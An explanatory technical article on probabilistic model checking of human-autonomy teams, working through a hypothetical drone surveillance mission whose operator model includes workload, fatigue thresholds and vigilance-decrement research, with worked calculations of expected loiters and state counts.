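# Probabilistic model checking of human-autonomy teams with operator fatigue and workload

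## The supervised mission and what a probabilistic model checker does

Probabilistic model checking takes a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random and computes how likely the system's possible outcomes are and what resources they use on average. Engineers have used it on communication protocols, airbag designs and mobile robots. In a human-autonomy team, where a machine does most of the work and a person supervises it, the model must also include how often the person makes mistakes and how much more often they do so when tired or busy.

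*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a small hypothetical mission in which a drone watches a road network. The map has six waypoints to photograph (w1 to w6) and nine road points along the roads between them (r1 to r9). Parts of the map are restricted operating zones (ROZs), where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. Each waypoint also has eight angle points around it, 45 degrees apart, because the direction of approach affects what the camera sees.

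Flights of this kind normally need at least two people, one to pilot the drone and one to steer the camera and interpret the images. In the imagined mission, the drone does most of the piloting, so a single remote operator steers the camera and judges each image. If an image is bad, the drone loiters, circling the same waypoint once more so the operator can try again. Otherwise it flies on. The operator also picks which road the drone takes out of the checkpoints (w2, w5 and w6), while the drone picks its own road everywhere else.

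A mission planner wants to know how long the mission will take and how much danger the drone will face. Both depend on chance because the operator's performance and route choices vary. A tired operator needs more attempts per waypoint, and each failed attempt makes the drone loiter. An operator who tends to choose the road through a zone exposes the drone to danger more often, however well it flies.

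### The mission as a Markov model

A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks, and two states are different if any one value differs. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* publishes the model files in full (a UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone). In that model, a state records the drone's position, the waypoints it has visited, the number of images the operator has processed, the operator's workload and the quality of the last image. One state, for example, has the drone at w5 with w1, w2 and w5 visited, four images processed, workload low and the last image good.

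A transition probability is the chance of moving from one state to a particular next one. Once the operator has accepted the image at w5, the file gives each of the three ways out (to r3, to r4 or straight to w4) a probability of 1/3. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so anything from the past that matters later must be part of that state. The model therefore includes a count of images so that it can represent operator fatigue.

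A model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and leaves nothing to decide, is a Markov chain. The operator in this mission is a Markov chain, road choices included. The drone is not. At w1, which is no checkpoint, it can leave by r1 or by r9, and the file attaches no probability to either. A Markov decision process (MDP) has room for this: some of its states offer a choice of actions, and each action comes with its own transition probabilities. Feng and colleagues write an MDP as a tuple,

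M = (S, s̄, A, δ)

S is the set of states, and s̄ is the initial state, in which the drone is at w1 and no image has been processed. A is the set of actions, which includes *loiter* and *fly*. For each state s and each action a available in s, δ gives a probability distribution over next states, so δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. A Markov chain is the special case in which every state has exactly one available action.

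A strategy is a rule that settles every choice, for instance "from w1 take r9, and from r9 go on to w2". Formally, it maps the whole path so far to an action, or to a probability distribution over the available actions. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that when the aim is simply to optimise the total accumulated on the way to a target, a strategy that depends only on the current state and never randomises is enough. Under a fixed strategy no choices remain, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

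In an MDP, a single strategy settles every open choice, whoever would make it in real life. This is why Feng and colleagues assign fixed probabilities to the operator's choice of roads. Had they left that choice open, the best strategy would have chosen the roads too, always to the drone's advantage. If the probabilities are unknown, the model has to become a stochastic game, in which the operator and the drone each have their own strategy.

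A reward structure assigns numbers to steps, and these add up along a path. The name is customary even when smaller totals are better. The files from PRISM define two reward structures for the mission. The first, "time", adds 10 units for each loiter and 60 for each leg of flight. A flight from w1 through r9 to w2 has two legs and takes 120 units; a single bad image at w2 raises this to 130. The second, "ROZ", adds 1 for each leg that starts inside a zone. Flying from w2 through r7 and r8 to w6 takes three legs, or 180 units, and adds 1 to the ROZ total because r8 lies in a zone. The expected total is the sum of all the paths' totals, each weighted by the probability of that path. The planner's two questions can now be stated exactly: what is the expected total of "time" until the drone has covered the waypoints, and what is the expected total of "ROZ"?

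### From the model to a number

Two established probabilistic model checkers are PRISM, developed by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, and Storm, an open-source tool about ten years old. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The user writes the model in a compact language, the tool expands it into an explicit table of states and transitions, and numerical routines solve a set of equations over that table. On request, the tool also returns the strategy that achieves the optimum.

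The expansion is a search that begins at the initial state, lists every state that one action can lead to, repeats this for each of those states, and ends when it finds no new ones. Short descriptions can produce long tables. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this with a children's board game about picking fruit. With two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, the table has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500. The drone alone has 63 positions (6 waypoints, 48 angle points, 9 road points). Feng and colleagues report that the mission model, with drone and operator combined, generally has about 60,000 states, which is small by the standards of the field. They put PRISM's capacity at up to 10¹⁰ states.

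A user of PRISM then states the question in temporal logic, a notation for what happens eventually, always or until something else does. For a mission that has to cover three of the waypoints, the line is

`R{"time"}min=? [ F w1&w2&w6 ]`

For this query, the model checker computes the minimum expected "time" total, over all strategies, until the drone has visited w1, w2 and w6. It also returns a strategy, which makes this a synthesis problem. The same tools also do verification, where they check whether a property holds under every possible strategy.

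Before any arithmetic, a search of the graph picks out the states from which the drone can finish with probability 1. From any other state the expected time is infinite; an operator with an accuracy of 0 would keep the drone circling over w1 for ever. For the states that remain, let V(s) be the smallest expected time still to go from s, and r(s, a) the time that action a costs there. Then

V(s) = min over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′) ]

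where A(s) is the set of actions available in s, the sum runs over all next states s′, and V(s) = 0 once the mission is complete. The best expected time from here is the cost of the next step plus the average of the best expected times from wherever that step leads, under the action that makes this sum smallest. Equations of this type are Bellman equations. The mission has one for each state, and they refer to each other in circles, because a loiter brings the drone back to the waypoint it was trying to leave.

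Most tools resolve this circularity with value iteration, which starts from a rough guess for V, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. For example, suppose that at one waypoint each attempt yields a good image with probability 0.8, and each bad image adds 10 units of loiter time. The expected loiter time x then satisfies x = 0.2 · (10 + x), so x = 2.5. Value iteration from 0 gives 2, then 2.4, 2.48 and 2.496, getting arbitrarily close to 2.5 but never reaching it.

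It proved hard to decide when to stop iterating. The common rule was to stop once two successive rounds gave nearly the same numbers. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers found that this rule could give arbitrarily wrong results. The rule fails because a sequence that is still far from its limit can also change very little per round. The remedy is to compute a second sequence that approaches the limit from above and to stop when the gap between the two is at most a chosen ε. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for the probability of reaching a goal.

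### Sampling instead of solving

The more familiar way to get such numbers is simulation. An analyst fixes a strategy, runs the mission a few thousand times on a computer with random draws for the operator, and averages the results. Each run follows a single path, whereas the equations above cover every path, including the rare ones.

Statistical model checking uses simulation to estimate a value. It draws random runs from the model and returns a confidence interval, which should contain the true value with at least a chosen probability, typically 95%. Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound if its intervals meet that requirement for every possible true value. They found that many existing tools are not sound, often because their intervals rely on the central limit theorem, an approximation that can fail on a finite number of runs. The main advantage of sampling is that the tool never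 stores the table of states, so it can handle models far too large to expand in memory.

Precision is what it pays with. Say a planner has fixed a strategy and wants the probability that the drone enters a zone at all. To be within ε of the truth with an error probability of at most δ (here just a number, not the transition function), a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 requires

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

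runs. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence that is about 18,400 runs, and for ε = 0.001 about 1.84 million. Other sound methods need fewer, though an extra decimal place stays expensive.

Expected mission time is even harder to estimate by sampling. The model doesn't limit how many bad images can occur in a row, so a run can last arbitrarily long. No statistical method can guarantee an estimate of the average of a quantity with no upper limit and an unknown distribution without more facts about the model's structure. Budde and colleagues prove that the facts available for any finite Markov chain are enough in theory, but the resulting bounds are useless in practice. They recommend instead a guaranteed lower bound that converges to the true value as the number of runs grows. With 60,000 states, there seems little reason to do this, since solving the equations is feasible and gives both a lower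 and an upper bound.

Kueffner and colleagues observe that people sample Markov chains because the model is known but too big, whereas they sample MDPs mainly because the transition probabilities are unknown. In their example, a coin shows heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses, so its true bias probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Estimating an operator's accuracy from training logs also gives an interval, and everything computed from that estimate is uncertain too.

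### What the guarantee covers

A model checker's result is correct for the model, to the numerical precision the user asked for, but does not extend to the aircraft or the person at the screen. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) make the same reservation about formal methods in general in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*.

The drone model simplifies the real mission considerably. Every leg counts as 60 units, whatever its length on the map, and the operator's workload is equally likely to be low or high before each image. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and ran their experiments on numbers they call fictional, chosen to agree with general trends in human-factors research. An expected time from this model may be exact to six decimals and still be no guide to how long a real flight will take. But we can use the model to see how the answer changes when an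 assumption changes, for example whether ten more images before fatigue sets in matter more or less than a better-trained operator. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues count this early questioning of a design's assumptions as a use of formal methods in its own right, and for the drone model it seems to me more defensible than predicting flight times.

### Why the 2015 model had to be new

Feng and colleagues started from a series of accidents in which the person and the machine each did something reasonable but the combination failed. In one, the operator of a Global Hawk, a large military drone, commanded it to taxi at 6 knots. Its mission-planning software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway and crashed. The team wanted to prevent such mismatches through reactive synthesis, in which a tool uses a model and a specification to generate a controller that satisfies the specification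 by construction. The tool can account for a person only if the model represents that person as states, actions and probabilities.

The operator models available at the time were unsuitable. Cummings had derived an upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise, and Savla and Frazzoli had derived queueing policies, rules for feeding tasks to an operator to keep the workload near its best level. Both treat the operator too abstractly to represent someone who rejects an image or picks a road. Stewart and co-workers did model decisions, but only between two options, and w2 has four roads out. Cognitive architectures, which are computer simulations of human thought and perception, covered much richer behaviour, but the resulting models lacked the concise mathematics that synthesis requires. Feng and colleagues therefore wrote their own model, which they describe as hypothetical.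 They based it on the broad findings that people make more errors under stress, make fewer with skill, and miss more the longer they keep watch.

Some of this has since changed. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) list a driver-assistance design whose driver model comes from the cognitive architecture ACT-R, so that obstacle can evidently be overcome. Formal modelling of workload has progressed more slowly. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes it as a relatively unexplored area.

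Probabilistic model checking has become common in robotics. Kwiatkowska and colleagues reviewed about 400 application papers from PRISM's own bibliography and found a shift from checking finished designs towards synthesising controllers, most apparent in robots and autonomous systems. Mobile robots in offices and care homes have solved MDPs repeatedly during operation, as their maps changed. In a real-world trial, underwater vehicles collecting data from sensor networks performed better with computed strategies than with the existing hand-designed ones. Because Kwiatkowska and colleagues build PRISM and drew on papers that use it, their count is better evidence of how widely the method is used than of its advantage over rivals.

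That survey has a separate category for models of people, which includes the 2015 drone mission and a study of diabetes patients with insulin pumps. The diabetes study used machine learning to extract patients' habits from a clinical dataset, then used a model checker to compute how those habits affected their blood sugar. The model of the drone's operator is not based on such a dataset.

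## How the operator and the vehicle are modelled and joined

The drone mission has one model for the operator and another for the drone, and the model checker joins them. In the file that PRISM publishes, each model is a module, a block of code with its own variables and commands. Because the models are separate, a planner can replace a novice operator with an expert by changing two numbers, without editing the road map.

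### The operator module

The operator module has four variables. `t` is the workload level (1 for low, 2 for high, 0 between images), and `s` is the verdict on the current image (1 for good, 2 for bad, 0 for none yet). `k` counts the operator's attempts, and `c` is the road the operator last picked at a checkpoint.

Every command has the same form, which the PRISM manual gives as

`[action] guard -> prob_1 : update_1 + ... + prob_n : update_n;`

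The guard is a condition on the current state. When it holds, the module can take the action, and one of the updates then happens, with the probability written in front of it. A prime marks a variable's new value, and PRISM keeps the old value of any variable that the update does not assign.

The operator's cycle starts when an image arrives. The action `image` has the guard `!stop & t=0 & s=0`, so it can occur only while the mission is running and the operator is between images. The model then draws a workload level, low with probability 1 − p and high with probability p. The file sets p to 0.5 for every image, regardless of the workload on the previous image.

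The action `process` models the attempt itself. For a rested operator under low workload, the guard requires `t=1` and `k<=COUNTER`, where `COUNTER` is the fatigue threshold. The first of the two possible updates, `accu_load1:(s'=1)&(k'=k+1)`, means that with probability `accu_load1` the image is good and the attempt counter `k` rises by one. Otherwise the image is bad, and the counter still rises by one. A matching command with `accu_load2` covers high workload. Two more commands apply once the counter has passed the fatigue threshold. They multiply both accuracies by the fatigue discount and leave `k` unchanged, which keeps the number of states finite.

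Feng and colleagues describe accuracy as skill in steering the camera, while the notes accompanying the file describe it as skill in analysing the image. The model uses one number for both, so it has no state in which the operator accepts a bad image, and a poor attempt only adds time. A real operator can also accept a useless photograph, and the drone then flies on without anyone noticing that the mission has failed at that waypoint.

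A bad image leads to a command short enough to show whole:

`[wait] !stop & s=2 -> (t'=0) & (s'=0);`

If the mission is still running and the verdict is bad, the drone circles again, and `t` and `s` return to 0 for the next image. After a good image, the action `go` releases the drone. At w1, w3 and w4, the operator does nothing more. At a checkpoint, the operator also picks a road as part of `go`, with fixed probabilities. Two of the checkpoints have a separate parameter for the probability of picking the dangerous road. At w6 this road is r8, picked with probability `risky6`, and r2 and r3 share the rest equally. At w2 it is r7, picked with probability `risky2`, and the three other roads share the rest.

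Feng and colleagues suggest getting these probabilities from training logs or from cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out how a person would respond to various events. They imagine a library of habits sorted by type of crossing, though nobody had built one for the 2015 model. One entry might record that an operator at a three-way crossing with a bridge takes the bridge half the time, and a planner could reuse that figure on a new map.

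The probabilities of choosing each road also stay fixed throughout the mission. In this model, a tired or busy operator takes worse pictures but is no more likely to pick the road through a zone. Feng and colleagues point out that making the choice of road depend on fatigue and workload would make the computed plans differ more between operators. This would be easy to code, but it would be hard to find out how strongly fatigue and workload affect the choice.

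### The vehicle module

The drone's module records which of the map's 63 positions the drone is in, which waypoints it has visited, whether it has an image ready to send, and whether it is on its way into or out of a waypoint.

A free choice, such as the one between r1 and r9 on leaving w1, appears in the code as two commands with the same guard. The first is

`[fly] w=1 & (a!=0) & r=0 & !in -> (r'=1);`

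If the drone is at one of w1's angle points and on its way out, it can fly to r1. The second command differs only in its ending, `(r'=9)`. The drone has a similar choice at w3 (r6 or w4) and at w4 (w3 or w5), and at every road point it can carry on or turn back. At the checkpoints, the guards also test `c`, so the drone can take only the road the operator chose. For example, it can leave w6 by r8 only if `c` is 2.

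In this version, the drone enters and leaves each waypoint at a random angle, with a one-in-eight chance of each. The angle has no effect on the operator's accuracy. It affects only danger, because three of the model's 48 angle points, two around w3 and one around w5, lie inside restricted zones. Feng and colleagues make better use of the angles in their stochastic game, where the operator may choose them.

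Two smaller conventions affect the totals. A waypoint counts as visited as soon as the drone arrives, before the operator has judged any image of it. The drone also needs a good image every time it passes a waypoint, including one it has already photographed. If it flies back through w1 to reach w2, the operator has to accept another image of w1 before the drone can leave.

### Joining the two

The *Composition and synchronisation* page of the PRISM manual gives the rule for running modules in parallel. If an action's name appears in both modules, they take that action together, and only when both guards hold. If the name appears in only one module, that module takes the action alone and the other does not change state. A module can read every variable in the model but can change only its own variables and any declared as global.

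In the drone file, the operator and the drone share three actions, `image`, `wait` and `go`. Only the operator has `process`. The drone has two actions of its own, `fly`, which moves it along one leg, and `camera`, which completes its arrival over a waypoint. In their paper, Feng and colleagues call the shared actions *loiter* and *fly*. Their *loiter* is `wait` in the file, and their *fly* covers both the release (`go`) and the leg that follows.

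Sharing an action also gives the operator authority over the drone. The drone's module allows `go` whenever the drone is over a waypoint, but the operator's module allows it only after a good image. The drone therefore has to stay until the operator is satisfied, although neither module contains this rule by itself.

The joined model is the product model, which Feng and colleagues write as M_OP ‖ M_UAV. Each of its states is a pair (s₁, s₂), with s₁ for the operator and s₂ for the drone. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the transition probabilities of the two modules, those of the product are

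- δ((s₁, s₂), a)((s₁′, s₂′)) = δ₁(s₁, a)(s₁′) · δ₂(s₂, a)(s₂′) if both modules have action a
- δ((s₁, s₂), a)((s₁′, s₂)) = δ₁(s₁, a)(s₁′) if only the operator has it
- δ((s₁, s₂), a)((s₁, s₂′)) = δ₂(s₂, a)(s₂′) if only the drone has it

The multiplication treats the two random draws as independent. When the drone leaves w6, the operator's half of `go` picks one of three roads and the drone's half picks one of eight exit angles, which makes 24 possible outcomes. If `risky6` is 0.5, the outcome "r8, by the third angle" has probability 0.5 · 1/8 = 0.0625. (The file departs a little from the textbook rule, because the operator's commands read the drone's position. Strictly, δ₁ there depends on s₂ as well.)

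Here is one visit to w6 with a single loiter, for an operator with accuracies 0.9 and 0.8 who has made three attempts so far.

| Action | Operator | Drone | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `image` | workload high | sends the image | 0.5 | 0 |
| `process` | bad image, `k` rises to 4 | no change | 0.2 | 0 |
| `wait` | clears workload and verdict | circles, has a new image ready | 1 | 10 |
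| `image` | workload low | sends the image | 0.5 | 0 |
| `process` | good image, `k` rises to 5 | no change | 0.9 | 0 |
| `go` | picks r8 | moves to the third angle point | 0.0625 | 0 |
| `fly` | no change | flies to r8 | 1 | 60 |

The whole sequence takes 70 time units and has a probability of about 0.0028. Leaving takes two steps, `go` and then `fly`, because both halves of a shared action use the state from before the step. The operator picks a road during `go`, so the drone can't act on that choice until `fly`.

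The time column also leaves out the operator's response time. The clock runs only while the drone circles or flies a leg, so an operator who stares at an image for a full minute adds nothing to the mission time. Feng and colleagues list response time among the human factors they would like to add. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, who describe this case in their survey, explain that a shared action assumes the message always gets through and both sides act at the same moment. The mathematics does not distinguish a sender from a receiver, although it is natural to picture the operator ordering a loiter and the drone obeying. Modelling a lost or delayed command would require extra states.

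Joining modules can introduce a choice that neither module had. If each has an action of its own available at the same moment, either can act first, and in an MDP the strategy also determines that order. Here, it would make no sense for the drone's planner to determine whether the operator thinks before or after the drone moves. The file avoids this because the two take turns. While the operator works on an image, the drone has no action it can take alone, and while the drone flies, the operator has no image to work on. This holds until the drone has covered the required waypoints.

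Multiplying the sizes of the model's parts shows roughly where its 60,000 or so states come from. There are 63 positions and 32 combinations of visited waypoints (w1 counts as visited from the start). With a fatigue threshold of 10, the counter `k` can take 12 values, since it rises once more when it equals the threshold. These give 24,192 combinations, before counting workload, verdict and the operator's last choice of road. Some combinations are unreachable (for instance, the drone cannot have visited w4 without passing w3 or w5), and PRISM stores only the reachable ones. A higher threshold adds values of `k`, so the number of states grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

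### Why the operator has no free choices

The operator module is probabilistic but has no nondeterministic choices, because the drone's strategy would resolve those too. Suppose someone replaced the probabilities at w6 with three commands that share the same guard, like the drone's at w1. PRISM would accept the file, but the operator's behaviour would then depend on the mission objective. With only w2 left to cover, optimising for the fastest mission would make the operator always pick r8, the short way through the zone, while optimising for the fewest zone entries would make the operator never pick it.

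Asking for the longest expected time instead of the shortest would not show the effect of the worst operator alone either, because the same strategy controls the drone, which would then also take the worst roads. Finding the drone's best strategy against the worst operator requires a stochastic game. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), the longer journal version of the work, uses both PRISM and PRISM-games, the PRISM extension for such games.

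With the operator's probabilities fixed, any strategy σ for the product is really a strategy σ′ for the drone. Feng and colleagues write this as

(M_OP ‖ M_UAV)^σ = M_OP ‖ (M_UAV^σ′)

where the superscript means "with this strategy in force". Joining the models and then applying the strategy gives the same Markov chain as applying it to the drone first and joining afterwards. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues add that a flight controller can carry out σ′ only if it can tell which state of its own model the drone is in.

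The drone needs little information about the operator to choose a road. Workload and verdict are both back at 0 whenever it makes that choice, and it receives the operator's last choice of road through `c`. The only other operator variable is the attempt counter, which the drone can track by counting the images it has sent. The best route may well depend on how tired the operator is, but the drone can follow it without a sensor on the operator, at least as long as fatigue depends only on the number of images.

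The drone can partly get around the operator's fixed probabilities. It must leave a checkpoint by the road the operator picks, but it can turn back at the first road point, return to the same checkpoint, send another image and get a new draw from those probabilities. Suppose only w2 is left to cover, and the operator at w6, who picks r8 nine times in ten, has this time picked r3. From r3, the drone is one leg from both w5 and w6. With a rested operator of accuracies 0.9 and 0.8, the expected time to w2 is about 246 units from w5 and 193 from w6 once the operator has accepted an image there. The fastest strategy is therefore to return to w6 for another draw. A real operator who had chosen r3 for a reason would presumably choose it again when the drone came back, but the model does not record the earlier choice. To prevent this, a modeller could forbid U-turns straight after a checkpoint, or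 make the operator's choice part of the state so that it stands on a second visit.

### How many extra loiters to expect

The operator's influence on mission time runs mostly through repeat loiters, and a short formula gives their average number. Let q be the average accuracy. If low workload has accuracy 0.9, high workload 0.8, and both are equally likely, then

q = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.85

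Let m be the mean number of repeat loiters at a waypoint before the operator gets a good image. With probability q, the first attempt succeeds and there are none. With probability 1 − q, the drone flies one loiter and is then back where it started, with m more to expect. So

m = (1 − q) · (1 + m), which gives m = (1 − q)/q

For q = 0.85, m = 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.176, or about one repeat loiter for every six visits. The drone needs no repeat in 85% of visits, one in 12.75%, and two or more in the remaining 2.25%.

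The step "back where it started" is right only if every attempt has the same chance of success. This holds in the drone file while the operator is rested, because the model redraws the workload after each loiter. If the workload instead stayed the same for a whole visit, the mean would be the average of 0.1/0.9 and 0.2/0.8, about 0.181. The difference is small here but grows as the two accuracies move further apart.

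A rested and competent operator hardly slows this drone down. At 10 time units per loiter, m = 0.176 adds less than 2 units per visit, while a single leg of flight takes 60. But m rises steeply as accuracy falls, reaching 1 at q = 0.5 and 3 at q = 0.25. The lowest accuracies on one of Feng and colleagues' charts are 0.2 and 0.1, which give q = 0.15 and an m of about 5.7 even before fatigue sets in. That adds about 57 units to each visit, nearly the time of an extra leg.

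### A smaller map for calculations by hand

PRISM can easily handle sixty thousand states, but that is far too many to follow by hand. Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, adapted the mission to study what a planner should do when they can give only a rough range for how much time matters relative to risk. The model file, which PRISM hosts with other material for a 2022 conference, keeps the operator almost unchanged and shrinks the map to a start, six waypoints (numbered 1 to 6) and a finish, connected by ten one-way roads.

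| Road | From | To | Time | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | start | finish | 6 | 5 |
| b | start | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| e | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| f | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| g | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| h | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| i | 5 | finish | 2 | 1 |
| j | 6 | finish | 3 | 0 |

A loiter takes 1 unit of time and adds no risk. The drone has a choice at only three places (the start, waypoint 1 and waypoint 4), which leaves four routes: a alone, b-c-e-g-i, b-c-e-h-j and b-d-f-j. It only has to reach the finish, not cover every waypoint. There are no checkpoints, so the operator never picks a road and can affect the mission's time but not its risk.

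Accuracy is 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and the two workloads are equally likely, so q is again 0.85 and m is 0.176. The drone needs a good image before it can leave each stop, including the start, but needs none at the finish. Road a therefore involves one stop, b-d-f-j four, and the two other routes five each. The expected number of repeat loiters is 0.18 on road a, 0.71 on b-d-f-j and 0.88 on each of the other two.

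The file includes fatigue, but the fatigue threshold is 100 times a parameter K, and Chen and colleagues ran it with K at 5, 10 and 20. Even at the lowest setting, the operator can make 500 attempts before tiring. On a map with at most five stops, that would take at least 495 bad images in one mission. Raising K makes the model larger, which is useful for testing computing speed but not for studying fatigue. For calculations with this map, we can treat the accuracy as 0.85 throughout, or lower it by hand to see what fatigue would do.

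The number of states can also be worked out by hand. At each stop, the operator and drone can be in eight situations: one with an image ready, two with an attempt under way (at low or high workload), four with a verdict given (good or bad, at either workload), and one with the drone cleared to leave. Seven stops give 56 situations, and the finish adds one more. With K = 5 the counter runs from 0 to 500, which gives 501 · 57 = 28,557 combinations. Of these, 156 are impossible because they put the drone too far along for the number of attempts made, such as at waypoint 6 with none. The remaining 28,401 match the figure Chen and colleagues report. Without the counter, which has no practical effect on this map, the model has only 57 states.

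## How fatigue lowers the operator's accuracy

The operator never has time to get tired on the small map but can on the surveillance map, because Feng and colleagues set fatigue to begin after only ten attempts in several experiments.

### The step rule

Let p(k) be the operator's accuracy when they have already made k attempts. The rule is

- p(k) = p(0) while k < T
- p(k) = f · p(0) once k ≥ T

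where T is the fatigue threshold and f the fatigue discount. With T = 10, the first ten attempts have full accuracy, and every later attempt has the discounted accuracy until the mission ends. (PRISM's file keeps the operator rested while `k<=COUNTER`, so a `COUNTER` of 10 really gives eleven rested attempts.)

The same T and f apply at both workload levels. With f = 0.7, an accuracy of 0.9 under low workload falls to 0.63, and 0.8 under high workload falls to 0.56. The average accuracy q therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.595, and the mean number of repeat loiters per visit becomes

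m = (1 − 0.595)/0.595 ≈ 0.681

compared with 0.176 for a rested operator. At 10 time units per loiter, a visit now costs about 6.8 units of circling instead of 1.8.

Fatigue raises the average number of attempts an operator needs per good image from 1/q to 1/(fq). With f = 0.7, every operator needs 43% more attempts, which adds more attempts for less accurate operators because they already need more when rested. A tired operator with q = 0.85 needs about 0.5 extra attempts per good image, while one with q = 0.5 needs about 0.86.

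In Feng and colleagues' experiments, changing T and f affected the results less than changing the initial accuracies did. The values they tried probably explain part of this. A discount of 0.7 lowers a good operator's accuracy to 0.595, whereas the least accurate operator on their charts starts at 0.15.

### Tiring part-way through a mission

Most missions would mix rested and tired attempts. Suppose the mission needs n good images and T is no greater than n. Even a perfect operator makes n attempts, so all T rested attempts take place in every run. On average they produce qT good images. The other n − qT have to come from a tired operator, at 1/(fq) attempts each. Exactly n attempts succeed and the rest are repeats, so

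expected repeats = T + (n − qT)/(fq) − n

The two longest routes on the small map have five stops each. If we give that map a threshold of 3, the rested attempts yield 2.55 good images on average, and the remaining 2.45 take 2.45/0.595 ≈ 4.12 attempts. The total is 7.12 attempts, of which 2.12 are repeats.

| Fatigue sets in | Expected repeats over 5 stops |
|---|---|
| from the start (T = 0) | 3.40 |
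| after 1 attempt | 2.97 |
| after 2 | 2.55 |
| after 3 | 2.12 |
| after 4 | 1.69 |
| after 5 | 1.26 |
| never | 0.88 |

Each additional rested attempt saves 1/f − 1 ≈ 0.43 repeats. This saving doesn't depend on the operator's average accuracy, so delaying fatigue saves as many repeats for a novice as for an expert. At T = 3, raising accuracy q from 0.85 to 0.90 reduces the repeats to 1.65, which is about what one more rested attempt would achieve.

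The formula fails when T is greater than n, because the operator may then finish before using up the rested attempts. For T = 6 and n = 5 it gives 0.83 repeats, fewer than for an operator who never tires, which is impossible. A version that works for any T is

expected repeats = n(1 − q)/q + R · (1/f − 1)/q

where R is the average number of good images still missing after T attempts. The first term is the count without fatigue, and the second is what fatigue adds. For T = 6, R is about 0.28 and the answer is 1.02.

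### The evidence from vigilance experiments

Feng and colleagues base the rule on a 1990 study of vigilance, the ability to keep watching or listening for faint or infrequent signals. In it, Makeig and co-workers at the US Naval Health Research Center had 13 Navy men spend 28 minutes listening for barely audible bursts of noise, as a sonar operator might. According to Feng and colleagues, response rates started to fall after as little as 3 minutes and eventually levelled off at 70 to 80% of the initial rate.

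The levelling-off supports the shape of the rule, in which accuracy drops and then holds, and makes f = 0.7 a defensible, if slightly pessimistic, value. But the study measured how often people responded to a sound, whereas the drone's operator steers a camera and judges pictures. The study also doesn't support a threshold of ten attempts. Feng and colleagues don't say how long a time unit is, but if it were a second, three minutes would be three legs of flight, enough for about two images.

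Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts that Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically during the Second World War, in radar operators who missed more signals as their watch went on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years of research.

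Accuracy usually declines more slowly and smoothly than the step rule assumes. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, which summarises earlier studies, reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15, and starts earlier when the task is harder. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* also describes a steady fall in accuracy with time on task. A modeller could reproduce such a curve without adding states, because the operator module already stores every value of k up to the threshold and p(k) could decline a little with each attempt. The earlier onset in harder tasks suggests that an attempt under high workload should tire the operator more than one under low workload, but the model adds 1 to k in both cases.

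A meta-analysis draws on more data than any single experiment, but it doesn't give a value for f. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field's first 75 years, describes the best-known one in this area, published by See and colleagues in 1995. It pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies of adults, published in English between 1980 and 1992. The studies measured perceptual sensitivity, which is how well someone tells signals from non-signals. For each condition, See and colleagues took the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by the square root of the error variance. An effect of 1 means that the drop was as large as the typical scatter in the data. That could be a fall from 95% correct to 90% or from 60% to 40%, which would call for quite different discounts.

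See and colleagues also asked which kinds of task show the decline, separating sensory tasks, such as noticing a change in brightness, from cognitive ones, such as spotting a zero among blurred digits. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, note that the size of the drop also differs between tasks that rely on memory and tasks that don't, which current theories don't explain well. The drone's operator presumably compares each image with a remembered idea of what the planner requires. That task is cognitive and relies on memory, so a figure from sonar listening may not apply to it.

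An operator who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from noise, or only more reluctant to report them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reviews recent arguments that much of the decrement is reluctance, driven by motivation and effort. This could reverse the effect of fatigue on the drone. An operator who checks images for faults and grows more reluctant to report them will accept more images, including bad ones. The drone would then loiter less as the operator tired, and the mission would be faster but less useful. The step rule cannot represent this, because it only lets fatigue add loiters.

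### Time, rest and sleep

Under this rule, fatigue depends on the number of attempts, so a quick series of images is as tiring as the same number spread over an afternoon. A long flight between waypoints does not change k, although waiting for something to happen wore down Mackworth's radar operators.

The modelled operator also never recovers. Once k reaches T, accuracy stays at f · p(0), even if the drone then flies for an hour without sending an image. Assessing the value of a break requires a fatigue variable that can fall as well as rise, as does modelling the rules for resting or relieving an operator, which a later section covers.

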